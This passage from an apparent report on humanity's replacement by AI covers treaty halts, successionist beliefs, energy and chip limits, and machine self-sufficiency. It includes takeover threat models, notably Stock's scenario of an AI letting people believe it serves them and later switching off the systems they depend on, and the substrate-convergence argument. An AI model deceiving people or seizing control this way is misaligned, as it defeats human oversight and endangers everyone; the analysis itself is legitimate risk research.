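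Scher and colleagues write that many experts put the probability of extinction from AI at around 10%. By that estimate, the benefits of a halt would easily outweigh its drawbacks. But Amadori and colleagues list estimates from 0%, by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, to above 95%, by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a pioneer in the study of these risks. If LeCun is right, a halt would have only drawbacks. The benefit also depends on the treaty holding, since a halt that only careful countries observed might help a careless one win the AI race.

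The treaty is meant to protect the human species, and it would also delay machines that could take over most decisions. But even a perfect halt would do little to stop firms from replacing workers, such as the insurer's claims handlers, with existing models, which can already do much of their work.

### One ban that held and one that didn't

In 1997, scientists in Scotland announced the birth of Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. Dozens of countries later banned human reproductive cloning. The United Nations adopted only a non-binding declaration against it in 2005, and the United States still has no federal law prohibiting it. Still, nobody has produced a verified human clone, even though Chinese researchers had cloned monkeys by early 2018.

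The restraint on human cloning has held largely because few people want to break it. Cloning often fails, and it would endanger the mother and the child. Couples who want a baby usually have better options. A country that cloned people would gain no army or industry from it for decades, if ever, so its rivals have no reason to race.

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons, but it has no inspection system. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its weapons programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people, many of them at institutes that also did civilian work. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the military's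 responsibility only in 1992. Ken Alibek, who helped to run the programme before he defected, recalled believing that the Americans were cheating too.

The incentives to cheat on a germ weapons ban also apply to AI, and they are probably stronger. Germ weapons are hard to aim and earn no money, while a more capable AI can make a company rich long before the military wants it. AI's civilian and dangerous uses also overlap almost completely. A government that suspects its rival of cheating could easily justify cheating too, as the Soviet Union did with germ weapons.

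Training a frontier model still takes thousands of specialised chips from a few suppliers and a great deal of electricity. While that remains true, a treaty on AI would be easier to check than the Biological Weapons Convention. Inspectors looking for Soviet anthrax had a harder task because germs can grow in an ordinary-looking vaccine plant. But if sixteen H100 chips, about what a well-funded university laboratory owns, became enough to train a dangerous model, inspectors would have to search every such laboratory.

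## Religious and political beliefs that oppose or assist replacement

Governments would sign a treaty like MIRI's only if enough people thought that keeping humans in charge was worth the money and power they would give up. Many beliefs about AI are only talked about. A belief affects what companies build when people take or leave jobs because of it, when politicians write it into law, or when it makes some kinds of work and investment shameful. Some successionists at AI companies already withhold their names out of shame, but they still work there.

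### Cosmists and Terrans

The AI researcher Hugo de Garis expects people to settle by force whether machines should replace humanity. In *What If AI Succeeds*, de Garis (1989) predicted that the main question in twenty-first-century politics would probably be which species should be dominant, and he called for a world conference on it. His later paper *The Artilect War* divides humanity into three camps. "Cosmists" want to build "artilects", godlike machines far more intelligent than people. "Terrans" want to stop them, because artilects might come to see humans as pests. "Cyborgs" want to become artilects by adding parts to their own brains, but Terrans would treat them as Cosmists.

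The table condenses the steps of his forecast and compares them with the situation in late 2026.

| De Garis's step | Has it come about? |
|---|---|
| Molecule-sized robots reveal how the brain works, and engineers copy it | No. Developers trained their systems on text and other data instead |
| Artificial brains become the world's largest industry | Partly. AI companies are enormous, but they mostly sell software, not brain-like robots |
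| A theory of intelligence explains how to increase it | No. Developers still rely heavily on trial and error |
| Machines get smarter every year and the public joins the debate | Yes |
| Cosmist, Terran and Cyborg political parties form | No. Both main American parties contain supporters of restrictions |
| Opponents assassinate chief executives and sabotage factories | Not as he describes. Opponents have mostly used votes, petitions and resignations |
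| Terrans seize a world government and start killing Cosmists | No. There is no world government to seize |
| Cosmists fight back, and billions of people die | No |

De Garis expects the war in the second half of the century, so it may be too early for the last steps he predicted to have happened. But the step that has clearly happened is the least surprising one, and he was wrong about how engineers would achieve it.

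His estimate of the deaths is very weak. He extends a curve through the Napoleonic Wars (1 million deaths), the First World War (20 million) and the Second (50 to 100 million) until it reaches billions. Three of the worst wars in two centuries can't establish a trend, and no war since 1945 has killed nearly as many people as the Second World War.

He has a better argument for expecting violence. Terrans would have to strike before the artilects became too clever to fight, and Cosmists would know this and arm themselves first. But Terrans would need to strike only if they couldn't stop the machines peacefully. For now, they can still vote, refuse permits and press for controls on chips.

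De Garis also gives reasons to think that the machines could be built by people who don't want to create a god. He expects the industry to become hard to stop as it grows, and the American and Chinese defence ministries to fear falling behind each other. When he asks his audiences whether humanity should build artilects despite the risk, they usually split between 40/60 and 60/40, but people who attend a talk on artilects are unlikely to be typical. Polls suggest that the general public is much more cautious.

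### The Pope's objection

De Garis describes Cosmism as a kind of religion for scientists, who would feel they were building gods. Pope Leo XIV objects to a similar ambition in *Magnifica humanitas*, his May 2026 encyclical (a papal letter on Church teaching). As Palladium explains, he warns against seeking transcendence through earthly means instead of faith, a temptation that recalls the promise to Eve that "ye shall be as gods".

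His case relies on personalism, a doctrine that the Catholic philosopher Jacques Maritain formulated in the 1930s. Maritain distinguished the *individual*, which includes someone's body, habits and social roles, from the *person*, the spiritual centre that can know and love God. Leo writes that AI systems "merely imitate certain functions of human intelligence". In his view, they can contain extensive knowledge of ethics without having a conscience, because they lack the spiritual capacity that gives people their dignity.

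If Leo is right, no machine could be humanity's heir, however well it reasoned. Progress in AI can't easily refute his claim, since it isn't about what machines can do. But readers who don't believe in a spiritual centre have little reason to accept it. And a machine without a soul can still take someone's job or run a ministry. Leo addresses that danger separately, calling for regulation to curb technological power. He also doesn't think it is enough for companies to align AI with human values unless people can openly discuss which values those are.

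In March, the Vatican (2026) published a theological document that discusses transhumanism and posthumanism by name, in relation to life as a gift. It includes a section on shaping one's identity from the body one is given. This view is hardest to reconcile with uploading, which would leave the body behind.

The Church has had at least some contact with AI developers. According to Palladium, Anthropic sought its advice on the "constitution" that sets out how its models should behave. Chris Olah, an Anthropic co-founder, sat beside Leo at the encyclical's presentation and said the company needed "moral voices that the incentives cannot bend". But advice about a model's character doesn't stop anyone from building the model. Investors were still eager to buy Anthropic's shares about six months later, so the encyclical doesn't seem to have made investing in AI shameful.

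The encyclical did persuade at least one sceptic to listen. The English professor John Plotz dreaded an encyclical on AI because of the Church's record with new ideas, including its treatment of Galileo. In *How I Learned to Fear AI*, Plotz (2026) says he felt guiltier about his dread the more carefully he read. Leo's warning that private companies now have more technological power than many governments particularly interested him. However, Plotz was already worried about what AI would do to human creativity, so he found an unexpected ally in Leo more than he changed his mind.

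Leo XIV dated *Magnifica humanitas* exactly 135 years after *Rerum novarum*, the encyclical in which Leo XIII called for humane working conditions and supported workers' associations. Catholic trade unions and political parties later took up Leo XIII's ideas and gave them a practical effect that the letter could not have had alone. It is too early to know whether anyone will organise around *Magnifica humanitas* in the same way.

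### Opposition without a shared faith

Secular humanists need a defence of humanity that doesn't depend on a soul. They could argue that machines threaten a fixed human nature, but the philosopher Shannon Vallor objects to the idea that there is one. Humanists who agree with her can't reject a technology just because it would change us, but they can still object if machines would take away our ability to decide what we become. This position leaves more room for transhumanism than Leo's does, because people might freely choose to change themselves a great deal.

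Politicians on the left and right already support some of the same restrictions. Steve Bannon signed the Statement on Superintelligence alongside people who agree with him about little else, and Josh Hawley and Bernie Sanders both back a moratorium on new data centres. They can vote for the same bill for different reasons, but those differences could matter later. Someone who mainly objects to billionaires owning AI might accept a very powerful system in public hands, while someone who thinks no machine should govern a human being would not. The AI industry could split such a coalition by giving one side what it wants.

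### Accelerationism and claims of inevitability

Accelerationists have less public support than their opponents, but they have a lot of money. The investor Marc Andreessen wrote "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto", and his firm, Andreessen Horowitz, helped fund Leading the Future, the political network that Greg Brockman also backs. Donations to candidates are a fairly direct way for a belief to influence the law, though an investor may want weak regulation simply because it is profitable.

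Andreessen writes in his manifesto that we "will always be the masters of technology", and he doesn't call for machines to succeed us. Anyone who shares his belief should oppose a handover. He also declares that people are conquerors, adapting a line from Filippo Marinetti, an Italian Futurist who helped to write the Fascist Manifesto. Accelerationists like Andreessen assist replacement only if they are wrong about people staying in charge, because they speed up the development of the machines that would take over.

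Others argue that nobody can stop the machines. Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, who founded the company Mechanize to automate work, write in "The future of AI is already written" that people can only hasten the technological revolution or wait for others to start it. This belief makes it easier to take a job building the machines that might otherwise seem shameful. But if they are right, the job achieves very little, because the machines would come without it.

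Spreading the claim that an outcome is inevitable can also help bring it about. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each of 100 engineers would refuse to build a dangerous system if they expected at least half of the others to refuse, and would build it otherwise. If they all expect 60% of the others to refuse, everyone refuses, but if they all expect 40%, everyone builds it, even though their values are the same in both cases. The claim of inevitability may still be right, since rival companies do have strong reasons to continue.

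### Thiel's argument that restraint invites tyranny

The investor Peter Thiel thinks that trying to prevent an AI disaster could be more dangerous than the disaster people fear. He presents this as a theory about the Antichrist, the figure whose rise begins the end times in Christian tradition. *Reason*'s "I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures" (2025) describes four lectures in which he warned about government overreach and a one-world state.

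Without the theology, the argument has four steps:

1. Nuclear weapons, pandemics and AI make people afraid that humanity will destroy itself.
2. The usual political answer to such global dangers is a global government.
3. Someone could therefore gain enormous power by talking about the dangers constantly and promising peace and safety.
4. Frightened people would not examine the terms closely, so they might accept an unjust peace in which technology stagnates.

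In the older sources, as Arc points out, the Antichrist is part of Armageddon. Thiel's Antichrist instead gains power by warning of Armageddon, and the argument depends mostly on this second claim. Lonsdale's *Taking Thiel Seriously on the Antichrist* quotes Thiel calling one-world governance the "default political solution" to existential risks.

Thiel's worry about power is reasonable, since officials could abuse the control over chips and research that MIRI's draft treaty would give them. De Garis imagines a scenario even closer to Thiel's fear, in which a Terran movement takes over a world government. But no current agreement or law comes close to giving officials this much power.

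His argument also ignores whether the warnings are true. A tyrant could exploit a real danger or an imaginary one, so constant talk of Armageddon is not evidence for or against it. Fortune (2026) adds that Thiel's Antichrist, a well-meaning technocrat who speaks of ethics and global coordination, looks exactly like the people who want to regulate Thiel. That resemblance is a reason to suspect that the argument is self-interested, though it could still be correct.

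The disagreement is about how likely and how bad each outcome is. Suppose a treaty cut the chance of human extinction by 5 percentage points but raised the chance of a permanent world tyranny by 10. Someone who thought tyranny half as bad as extinction would be indifferent, because 5 × 1 = 10 × 0.5. To justify opposing the treaty, Thiel would have to defend numbers less favourable to it than these. He would also have to count the risk of tyranny without a treaty, since MIRI's researchers fear that whoever controls the first superintelligence could impose one.

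Thiel doesn't defend unlimited risk. The Hoover Institution, which interviewed him, describes him as calling for balanced globalization. He spent about $15 million supporting J. D. Vance's 2022 Senate campaign, and Vance became vice president in 2025. But there is no good evidence that Thiel's theology has changed American policy. Donald Trump can reject limits on AI because he wants economic growth or an advantage over China, without sharing Thiel's beliefs about the Antichrist.

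### Why successionism might spread

Jan Kulveit, who led the work on gradual disempowerment, tries to explain why people might come to accept replacement whether or not the arguments for it are sound. Kulveit (2025), in *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, treats ideas as memes, units of culture that people copy from one another and change as they do so. His explanation goes roughly as follows:

1. People feel distress when their beliefs conflict. Psychologists call this cognitive dissonance.
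2. AI causes a lot of it. Many developers know the arguments that AI could be disastrous, but keep building it and want to think of themselves as good. People also grieve at becoming obsolete, dread extinction, fear ending up on the wrong side of history, and have learned to associate technology with progress.
3. They therefore want a belief that makes AI developers heroes, puts them on the right side of history and promises a good future.
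4. People combine existing ideas until some combination meets this demand. They can say that humans are cruel apes, that preferring humans is like racism, that AIs are our children, or that nobody can stop progress.
5. The combinations that relieve the most distress spread, even if they are false.

Kulveit expects the pressure to be strongest among people close to AI development and to grow as very capable AI gets nearer. He doesn't claim most of them will become successionists. A developer can relieve the same distress by deciding that the risk is low, or that it is better for responsible people to build AI first.

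Kulveit also thinks chatbots could spread these ideas. A chatbot character that claims to be conscious may win users' sympathy and attention, which would encourage them to keep using it and share what it writes. AI companies have a reason to discourage such claims, since they want their products to seem harmless. He leaves open which effect is larger.

A simple survey couldn't test all this, since successionists might be more likely to apply for jobs at AI companies. Researchers could instead question people before they joined an AI company and again two years later, and compare them with people who joined other software firms. If Kulveit is right, successionism would increase more among those at AI companies, particularly those who took the risks seriously at the start but kept building. Researchers could also remind randomly chosen developers of the dangers and see whether they agreed more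 with successionist claims than the other developers did. If people who felt no distress adopted the view just as often, that would be evidence against Kulveit's explanation.

Some cases don't fit easily with Kulveit's explanation. Derek Shiller is a philosopher with no AI product to justify, and Hans Moravec welcomed mechanical successors in the 1980s, when AI programs had no common sense. Kulveit can answer that he is explaining why such ideas spread, not who first thought of them. But some successionists may simply have found the arguments convincing, without ever feeling the distress he describes.

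The explanation also fits the other side suspiciously well. Someone who believes that AI will probably kill everyone can be a hero too, by trying to save the world. Expecting disaster can even be comforting, because further bad news hurts less and nobody can blame you much for failing. Someone who dismisses AI as a fad gets relief with even less effort. A comforting belief isn't necessarily false, so Kulveit, who thinks successionism is both false and dangerous, has to argue for that separately. His explanation is more useful for predicting that people who keep building AI will be more tempted by successionism, and people who fight AI by the expectation of disaster.

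Kulveit hopes that people who know about this pressure will be more careful when an idea conveniently makes them heroes. One of his own arguments is that successionists often defend the modest claim that some kind of successor might someday be good, then act as if this justified the successors that companies are likely to build now.

### Giving up the choice of goals

A belief could make people lose control of their future even if every machine obeyed them. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define control as the ability to set goals that are plausibly attainable but not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. They point out that a farmer with a great harvest will still go hungry if he can't cook. Similarly, people could have power over AI and still fail to get what they want from it.

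By their account, anyone in control has to do four things: set goals and change them when necessary; observe, decide and act in a continuous loop; have enough capacity to deal with obstacles; and keep smaller goals in line with larger ones. Fears about disobedient AI mostly concern the last three, while successionism threatens the first. If a government became convinced that AI should choose the country's aims, and told it to do so, the AI would be following instructions, but people would no longer be setting the goals.

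Chin and colleagues count giving up after a first failure among the ways to lose control. Claims that machines are bound to replace humanity could lead people to give up even earlier, before they have tried to stay in charge, because they no longer think they can.

A successionist could reply that choosing a handover is a way of setting a goal. That is true for the people who make the choice, but control also requires the ability to reverse it. Voters who let a central bank set interest rates can take the power back. If machines couldn't be removed from government, later generations would have to live with a choice they never made. Kulveit suggests that humanity should become much wiser before deciding whether it wants successors. A permanent ban on superintelligence would also bind later generations, though less tightly, because they could repeal it.

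## Energy, materials and ecology as limits

Shortages of electricity or chips could slow AI developers even if nobody persuaded them to slow down. Once built, AI systems that relied on people to mine their metals and repair their power stations would have a reason to keep those people alive.

### Generating and delivering electricity

The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, estimates that the world's data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025. That year it projected about 945 TWh for 2030. Dividing by the 8,760 hours in a year converts these totals into average power:

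485 TWh ÷ 8,760 hours = 55 gigawatts (GW)

945 TWh ÷ 8,760 hours = 108 GW

A large nuclear reactor supplies about 1 GW, so data centres would need the output of some 53 more reactors. Newer projections are slightly higher. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* gives 950 TWh. Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026) reports 1,000 TWh, or 114 GW, from the IEA's World Energy Outlook of November 2026. TechRadar's *Could data center growth halt by 2030?* cites 1,200 TWh from the research firm Gartner. That is more than double today's consumption, although the article raises the possibility that power shortages will halt AI's progress.

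The world can probably generate the extra electricity that data centres would need. They use about 1.5% of the world's electricity, according to Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026). The IEA's director, Fatih Birol, expects the world to add about 12,000 GW of generating capacity in ten years, according to Infobae's *La capacidad eléctrica mundial crecerá más del doble en la próxima década* (2026). Even if the new plants averaged only a fifth of their capacity, they would supply 2,400 GW, about 40 times the extra 59 GW that data centres would need by 2030 under the newest IEA projection.

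Higher electricity prices are unlikely to stop developers either. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, points out that energy is cheap compared with AI hardware. An Nvidia H100 chip cost about $31,000 in 2025 and draws about 0.7 kilowatts. AI chips use only about 40% of a data centre's power, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, a page from a research organisation that tracks AI trends, so the total is about 1.75 kilowatts per chip. At an assumed price of 8 cents a kilowatt-hour, four years of electricity would cost:

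1.75 kilowatts × 35,040 hours × $0.08 = $4,900.

Doubling the price of electricity would raise the combined cost of the chip and its power by 14%, from about $36,000 to $41,000. A company willing to pay for the chip would probably pay the increase too.

Getting the electricity to the data centre is harder. More than 2,500 GW of power plants, storage projects and large consumers are waiting for grid connections, Infobae reports. In Northern Virginia, Texas, Denmark and Finland, planned data centres would need far more power than the local grids can currently support. Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* says renewable power plants take one to five years to build, while transmission projects can take three to five times as long. Local opposition can add to the delay, as the pause in Texas did.

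Some companies avoid the wait by generating their own power. Elon Musk's xAI used gas turbines to bring a 140-megawatt data centre into operation in 122 days. But the IEA calculates that reliable on-site gas power requires generating capacity 30% to 70% above the data centre's demand. Turbines are also scarce after orders rose 70% in 2025.

Data centres could also use less power when the grid is busiest. Ostrovsky writes that if they cut their annual consumption by 0.25% this way, the American grid would have room for another 76 GW. That is the same as switching off completely for about 22 hours a year. He concedes that data centres would already be doing this if it were easy.

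On current trends, a single training run for a frontier model could require 10 GW of power by 2030, while the largest American power plant has a capacity of about 7 GW. Developers could get around this limit by connecting several data centres with fibre-optic cable. Epoch AI notes that Google DeepMind has already trained models across more than one site.

The grid will therefore probably delay AI development, perhaps substantially, without capping it. If the present trend continues, American AI data centres alone could need 100 GW by 2030. The IEA expects the whole world to add only about 120 GW of data-centre capacity by then, three quarters of it for AI, partly because it thinks bottlenecks will slow construction.

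### Efficiency against demand

The energy needed for a given AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year, according to the IEA. But AI-focused data centres used 50% more electricity in 2025 than the year before. If both figures applied to all AI work, the amount of work, measured in tasks of the previous year's kind, would have grown fifteenfold:

1.5 ÷ 0.1 = 15.

Many users started using AI to make videos, solve harder problems or run agents, which can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text answer. The fifteenfold increase therefore doesn't mean that users asked fifteen times as many questions.

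Developers have also used efficiency gains in training to build larger models rather than to save power. Epoch AI finds that AI hardware becomes about 40% more energy-efficient each year, while the power required to train frontier models has doubled annually. If training runs last equally long, developers can use about 2.8 times as much computing as the year before (2 × 1.4).

Efficiency gains also mean that even a strict ceiling on electricity would not stop AI from improving. If data centres' electricity use stopped growing in 2030, but companies kept replacing their chips and the 40% annual improvement in efficiency continued, the same electricity would support 5.4 times as much computing after five years (1.4⁵). Better algorithms would add to that gain.

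### Memory chips

Chip production has been harder to expand. To make an AI chip, manufacturers have to package processors, known as logic, together with high-bandwidth memory, which supplies them with data. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), packaging was the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025, until the chipmaker TSMC expanded its capacity; memory then became the bottleneck, and advanced logic is likely to become a more serious one over the next few years.

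Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used more than 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory for their AI chips, but only about 12% of its advanced logic. By outbidding every other customer, they could have obtained about eight times as much logic (1 ÷ 0.12 = 8.3), leaving none for phone and laptop makers, but at most 11% more memory (1 ÷ 0.9 = 1.11). To get more memory than that, they had to wait for new factories.

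The South Korean chipmaker SK Hynix expects the memory shortage to last through 2030, according to *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says* (Ganglani, 2026). The IEA expects it to last at least through 2027. SK Hynix blames difficult manufacturing processes and the time needed to build factories, but TechRadar's *RAM 'demand exceeding supply to persist through 2030' warns SK Hynix* (2026) points out that chipmakers also have an interest in promising investors high future profits.

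SK Hynix plans to spend at least 40 trillion won ($30 billion) on capacity this year, a third more than in 2025, and customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines. *Beyond the Memory Cycle* (Howell, 2026) discusses the risk that manufacturers will build too much capacity. Memory supply limits how many AI chips companies can make in a given year, but this investment makes it unlikely to be a permanent limit.

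### Water and minerals

Google used 10.9 billion gallons of water in 2025, or about 30 million gallons a day. Willison compares this with the 120 golf courses in California's Coachella Valley, which each use about 750,000 gallons a day, so 40 of them would use as much as Google. This is only one company's consumption, and even a comparatively small amount can strain a town that is short of water. But developers can choose wetter places or cooling systems that use less water, though often more electricity. Water shortages can block particular sites and raise costs, but they probably can't cap AI development worldwide.

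Minerals could cause longer delays. Data centres need critical minerals for their power electronics and batteries, and a few countries, notably China, dominate the supply of some of them. The IEA reports that governments have already restricted trade in some of these materials. New mines and refineries take years to open, so an export ban could seriously hold back developers in the targeted country, but the country that imposed it could keep building.

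| Limit | Likely effect on AI development | Main ways around it |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity generation | Raises the price modestly | New power plants |
| Grid connections | Delay it, often by years | On-site power, flexible use, other regions |
| Memory chips | Cap each year's chip production, so delay it | New factories |
| Water | Raises the price and rules out some sites | Other sites or cooling systems |
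| Minerals | Delay it, and could cap one country's output for a time | Other suppliers, stockpiles, substitutes |

The delays could still help if governments used them to agree on rules. Without new rules, developers would build much the same machines a few years later.

### Could the machines run without people?

*Closure* is the share of parts, energy and upkeep that a machine economy can supply for itself without human labour. To explore this idea, a NASA study team spent the summer of 1980 designing a factory that could copy itself on the Moon. The first factory would weigh about 100 tonnes. Its robots would use solar power to dig up lunar soil, extract useful materials, make parts and assemble a second factory.

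The researchers divided closure into three requirements. The factory had to produce and handle all the necessary materials, supply enough energy in the right form, and control the whole process. They thought it could make most of its own parts, but expected it to keep relying on Earth for light items that are hard to manufacture, such as microchips and precision instruments.

Suppose a factory can make 96% of its copy by weight. Each copy then requires this much from Earth:

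100 tonnes × (1 − 0.96) = 4 tonnes.

If one factory and all its copies each copy themselves once a year, there will be 1,024 factories after ten years. Each copy needs four tonnes of parts from Earth, so Earth will have sent 4,092 tonnes for the 1,023 copies. But if Earth can send only 40 tonnes a year, the factories can build at most ten copies a year, however many of them there are, and the doubling stops after the fourth year.

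Parts also wear out. If the imported parts last eight years, each factory needs half a tonne of replacements a year, so imports of 40 tonnes a year can maintain at most 80 factories. If Earth stopped sending parts, every factory would eventually fail, even though each can make 96% of itself.

Measuring closure by weight can also overstate it. A factory that makes everything except its microchips might have 99% closure by weight and still be unable to build a working copy of itself. The important questions are whether the missing parts are essential and whether someone can refuse to supply them.

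Chips are also among the hardest parts to make on Earth. A machine economy would need something like TSMC's factories and ASML's chipmaking machines, each with more than 100,000 parts, as well as the suppliers of those parts and the suppliers' own tools. AI can help design a better chip, but manufacturing it would still require lenses, pure chemicals and spare pumps.

Mining and power are partly automated. Driverless trucks carry ore at some Australian mines, but people maintain the trucks. Solar panels can work for decades with little attention, while gas turbines need regular overhauls and power lines need repairs after storms. Repair is probably harder to automate than routine production, because a robot has to diagnose unfamiliar faults and reach parts in awkward places.

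A factory can have almost no workers and still have low closure. At the Japanese company FANUC, robots build other robots, reportedly for weeks without supervision. But people outside the factory still supply many of the components, and people repair the machinery.

More robots would also need more memory chips. Micron, another memory maker, estimates that a humanoid robot could need at least 200 gigabytes of memory. At 200 gigabytes each, a million robots would need about as much memory as 700,000 of Nvidia's B300 AI chips, which carry 288 gigabytes each. Robots and AI chips use different types of memory, but some of the same companies make both, so a fast expansion of robots could prolong the shortage.

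Machine closure is therefore still low, and AI that killed everyone today would soon lack replacement parts and maintenance. But no known law of physics prevents full closure. Humans and their machines already make everything the world economy needs, so full closure would require machines to take over every task people now do in that economy. Machines that did this would also meet Roden's condition of independence.

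### Gregory Stock's argument that humans are useful

The biophysicist Gregory Stock thinks a superintelligence would have good reason to keep people around while it still needed their work. Stock (2026), in *'We're the best servants anyone could dream of!'*, imagines an AI that wants more electricity, memory, advanced chips and rare-earth minerals. People already provide all of these cheaply. The AI could let them believe it was serving them, which would be easier than fighting them.

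Stock's argument, which resembles one Samuel Butler made in 1863, is strong against an early attempt at extermination, because the AI would be destroying its own supply chain. But it offers little reassurance to people who want to remain in charge, because the humans in Stock's account are servants. It also doesn't apply to everyone, since most of the world's eight billion people have nothing to do with making chips or generating electricity.

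The argument also weakens as closure increases. Stock himself describes how an AI could get rid of humanity by waiting a century. During that time, people would mass-produce robots to run their factories, train them to do everything humans do, and put AI in charge of transport, homes and commerce. The AI would then switch itself off, stopping the systems people had come to depend on. By then, it would have no practical reason to keep people, because robots could do their work.

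Stock finds it implausible that AI would replace humanity because he sees no motive for it. People need few resources compared with the energy available to an advanced civilisation, and he thinks AI would prefer the cold vacuum of space to a wet planet. But an AI could still harm people as a side effect, like the engineer in Tegmark's example who floods an anthill to build a hydroelectric dam.

Space is also less convenient for computers than Stock suggests. In a vacuum no air or water can carry heat away, so a computer has to radiate it. At 27°C, a perfect radiator gives off about 460 watts per square metre from one side, so a 1 GW data centre would need a surface of about 2.2 square kilometres:

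1,000,000,000 watts ÷ 460 watts per square metre = 2.2 million square metres.

Machines might build such radiators, but at least at first they would have reasons to stay on Earth, close to the factories and the people who serve them.

### Would climate damage or collapse stop AI?

AI is a fairly small cause of climate change. The IEA projects that data centres will cause about 350 million tonnes of emissions in 2035, around 2% of the electricity sector's total. Heat and drought could still make data centres more expensive to cool, and storms could damage grids and chip factories.

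Only severe damage would stop AI development completely. The COVID-19 pandemic disrupted trade and contributed to a chip shortage that forced carmakers to halt production, but AI companies kept training larger models. In April 2026, Epoch AI judged that a prolonged crisis in the Strait of Hormuz, a major route for oil and gas, would slow the construction of data centres but probably not derail it. Neither crisis came close to a collapse of civilisation, so they are poor evidence of how a collapse would affect AI development.

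In a real collapse, chipmaking would probably stop early, because it depends on specialised factories in several countries and reliable trade among them. Existing data centres could run for longer. If 10% of their working chips failed each year (an invented rate) and nobody could replace them, about 35% would still work after ten years (0.9¹⁰). But without people to maintain the power supply, most data centres would probably stop much sooner.

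A crisis short of collapse might do more to remove the restraints on AI than to remove AI itself. Governments facing food shortages or war could stop paying inspectors and leave treaties while their armies kept the data centres running. They might also let machines make more decisions because they had lost experienced officials or wanted to act faster than an enemy.

If civilisation collapsed before machines could maintain themselves, the machines would fail too, but if it collapsed afterwards, they might survive while people lost the ability to oppose them. In either case, collapse would be a terrible way to prevent replacement, because it could kill a large share of humanity. The survivors might also rebuild the machines.

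### A living planet, or one remade for machines

James Lovelock, the English scientist who developed the Gaia hypothesis that life helps keep Earth habitable, expected self-sufficient machines to protect the living world. In *Novacene* (2019), he predicted that electronic beings thinking up to 10,000 times faster than humans would become Earth's leading form of life. He argued that these beings would need a cool planet and would want to preserve living things because they help cool it. Electronics can withstand more heat than animals, but Lovelock thought a much hotter planet with oceans would become too corrosive for machines.

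His argument assumes that machines will stay on Earth, that they will need its whole surface to be cool, and that life will be the best way to cool it. None of these is certain. Machines could cool their own buildings, as data centres already do, or put mirrors in space to block some sunlight. The Sun brightens by only about 10% in a billion years, so they would have plenty of time to find alternatives to forests and plankton.

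Even if Lovelock is right about all three, machines might not need humans. Life helped regulate Earth's climate for billions of years before humans existed, and humans are currently heating the planet. Machines that need a cool planet would therefore have more reason to protect algae than people, though they might keep people out of curiosity or affection.

Forrest Landry and Remmelt Ellen, who write about AI safety, expect nearly the opposite. Their "substrate needs convergence" argument concerns the physical material, or substrate, from which machines are made. It goes roughly as follows:

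1. AI becomes part of a machine system that can maintain and reproduce itself.
2. Its parts vary, and the variants whose effects on the world help them survive and spread become more common.
3. Artificial parts need different conditions from living bodies. Factories can use extreme heat and toxic chemicals, for example, and electronics don't need breathable air.
4. No controller, including the AI itself, can predict and correct all the effects of so many parts.
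5. Over time, the machines change the environment to suit themselves until humans can't survive in it.

This extends Dan Hendrycks's concern about natural selection from whole AI systems to machine parts. The AI doesn't have to dislike people, or even want what its parts are gradually bringing about.

The second premise is weaker for software than for animals, because computers can copy information very accurately. Suppose a computer stores each bit three times and uses the value that at least two copies share. If each copy independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, the chance of getting the wrong value is about:

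3 × (1/1,000)² = 3 in a million.

More copies would make errors even rarer. But Landry and Ellen can reply that copying errors aren't the only source of variation. Machines wear out differently, learn from experience and redesign their parts, and a small change in an intelligent system's goals could cause a large change in its behaviour.

The argument also requires variation to escape control. The cells in a human body vary and compete, and some become cancerous, but the body usually suppresses them for decades. A single AI that ran all the machines might suppress harmful parts in the same way, perhaps for much longer. Competing AIs would have more trouble, since each might tolerate a part that damaged the environment if the part gave it an advantage. The argument gives no reliable timescale, and people could reasonably respond differently to a danger that takes fifty years than to one that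 takes a million.

Under the third premise, machines can tolerate conditions that would kill people, but it does not follow that they need those conditions everywhere. Chip factories already keep toxic chemicals inside pipes and unusually clean air inside buildings, which is much cheaper than changing the whole planet's air.

Rapid growth could still damage the planet, even without natural selection among machine parts. Nearly all the energy that machines use ends up as heat. The world currently uses about 20 terawatts (TW) of power, while Earth absorbs about 120,000 TW from the Sun. If machines produced waste heat equal to 1% of that sunlight, or 1,200 TW, they would add about 2.4 watts per square metre of Earth's surface, close to the current warming effect of human activity.

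Reaching 1,200 TW would require a sixtyfold increase in energy use, which would take about 140 years at 3% annual growth or about 16 years at 30%. The heat limit applies mainly to nuclear and fossil energy, or sunlight collected in space, since solar panels on the ground mostly use sunlight that would have warmed Earth anyway. Lovelock's machines would have a reason to switch to such panels or stop growing. But if several groups of machines were competing, each would gain from its own growth while sharing the heat with all the others.
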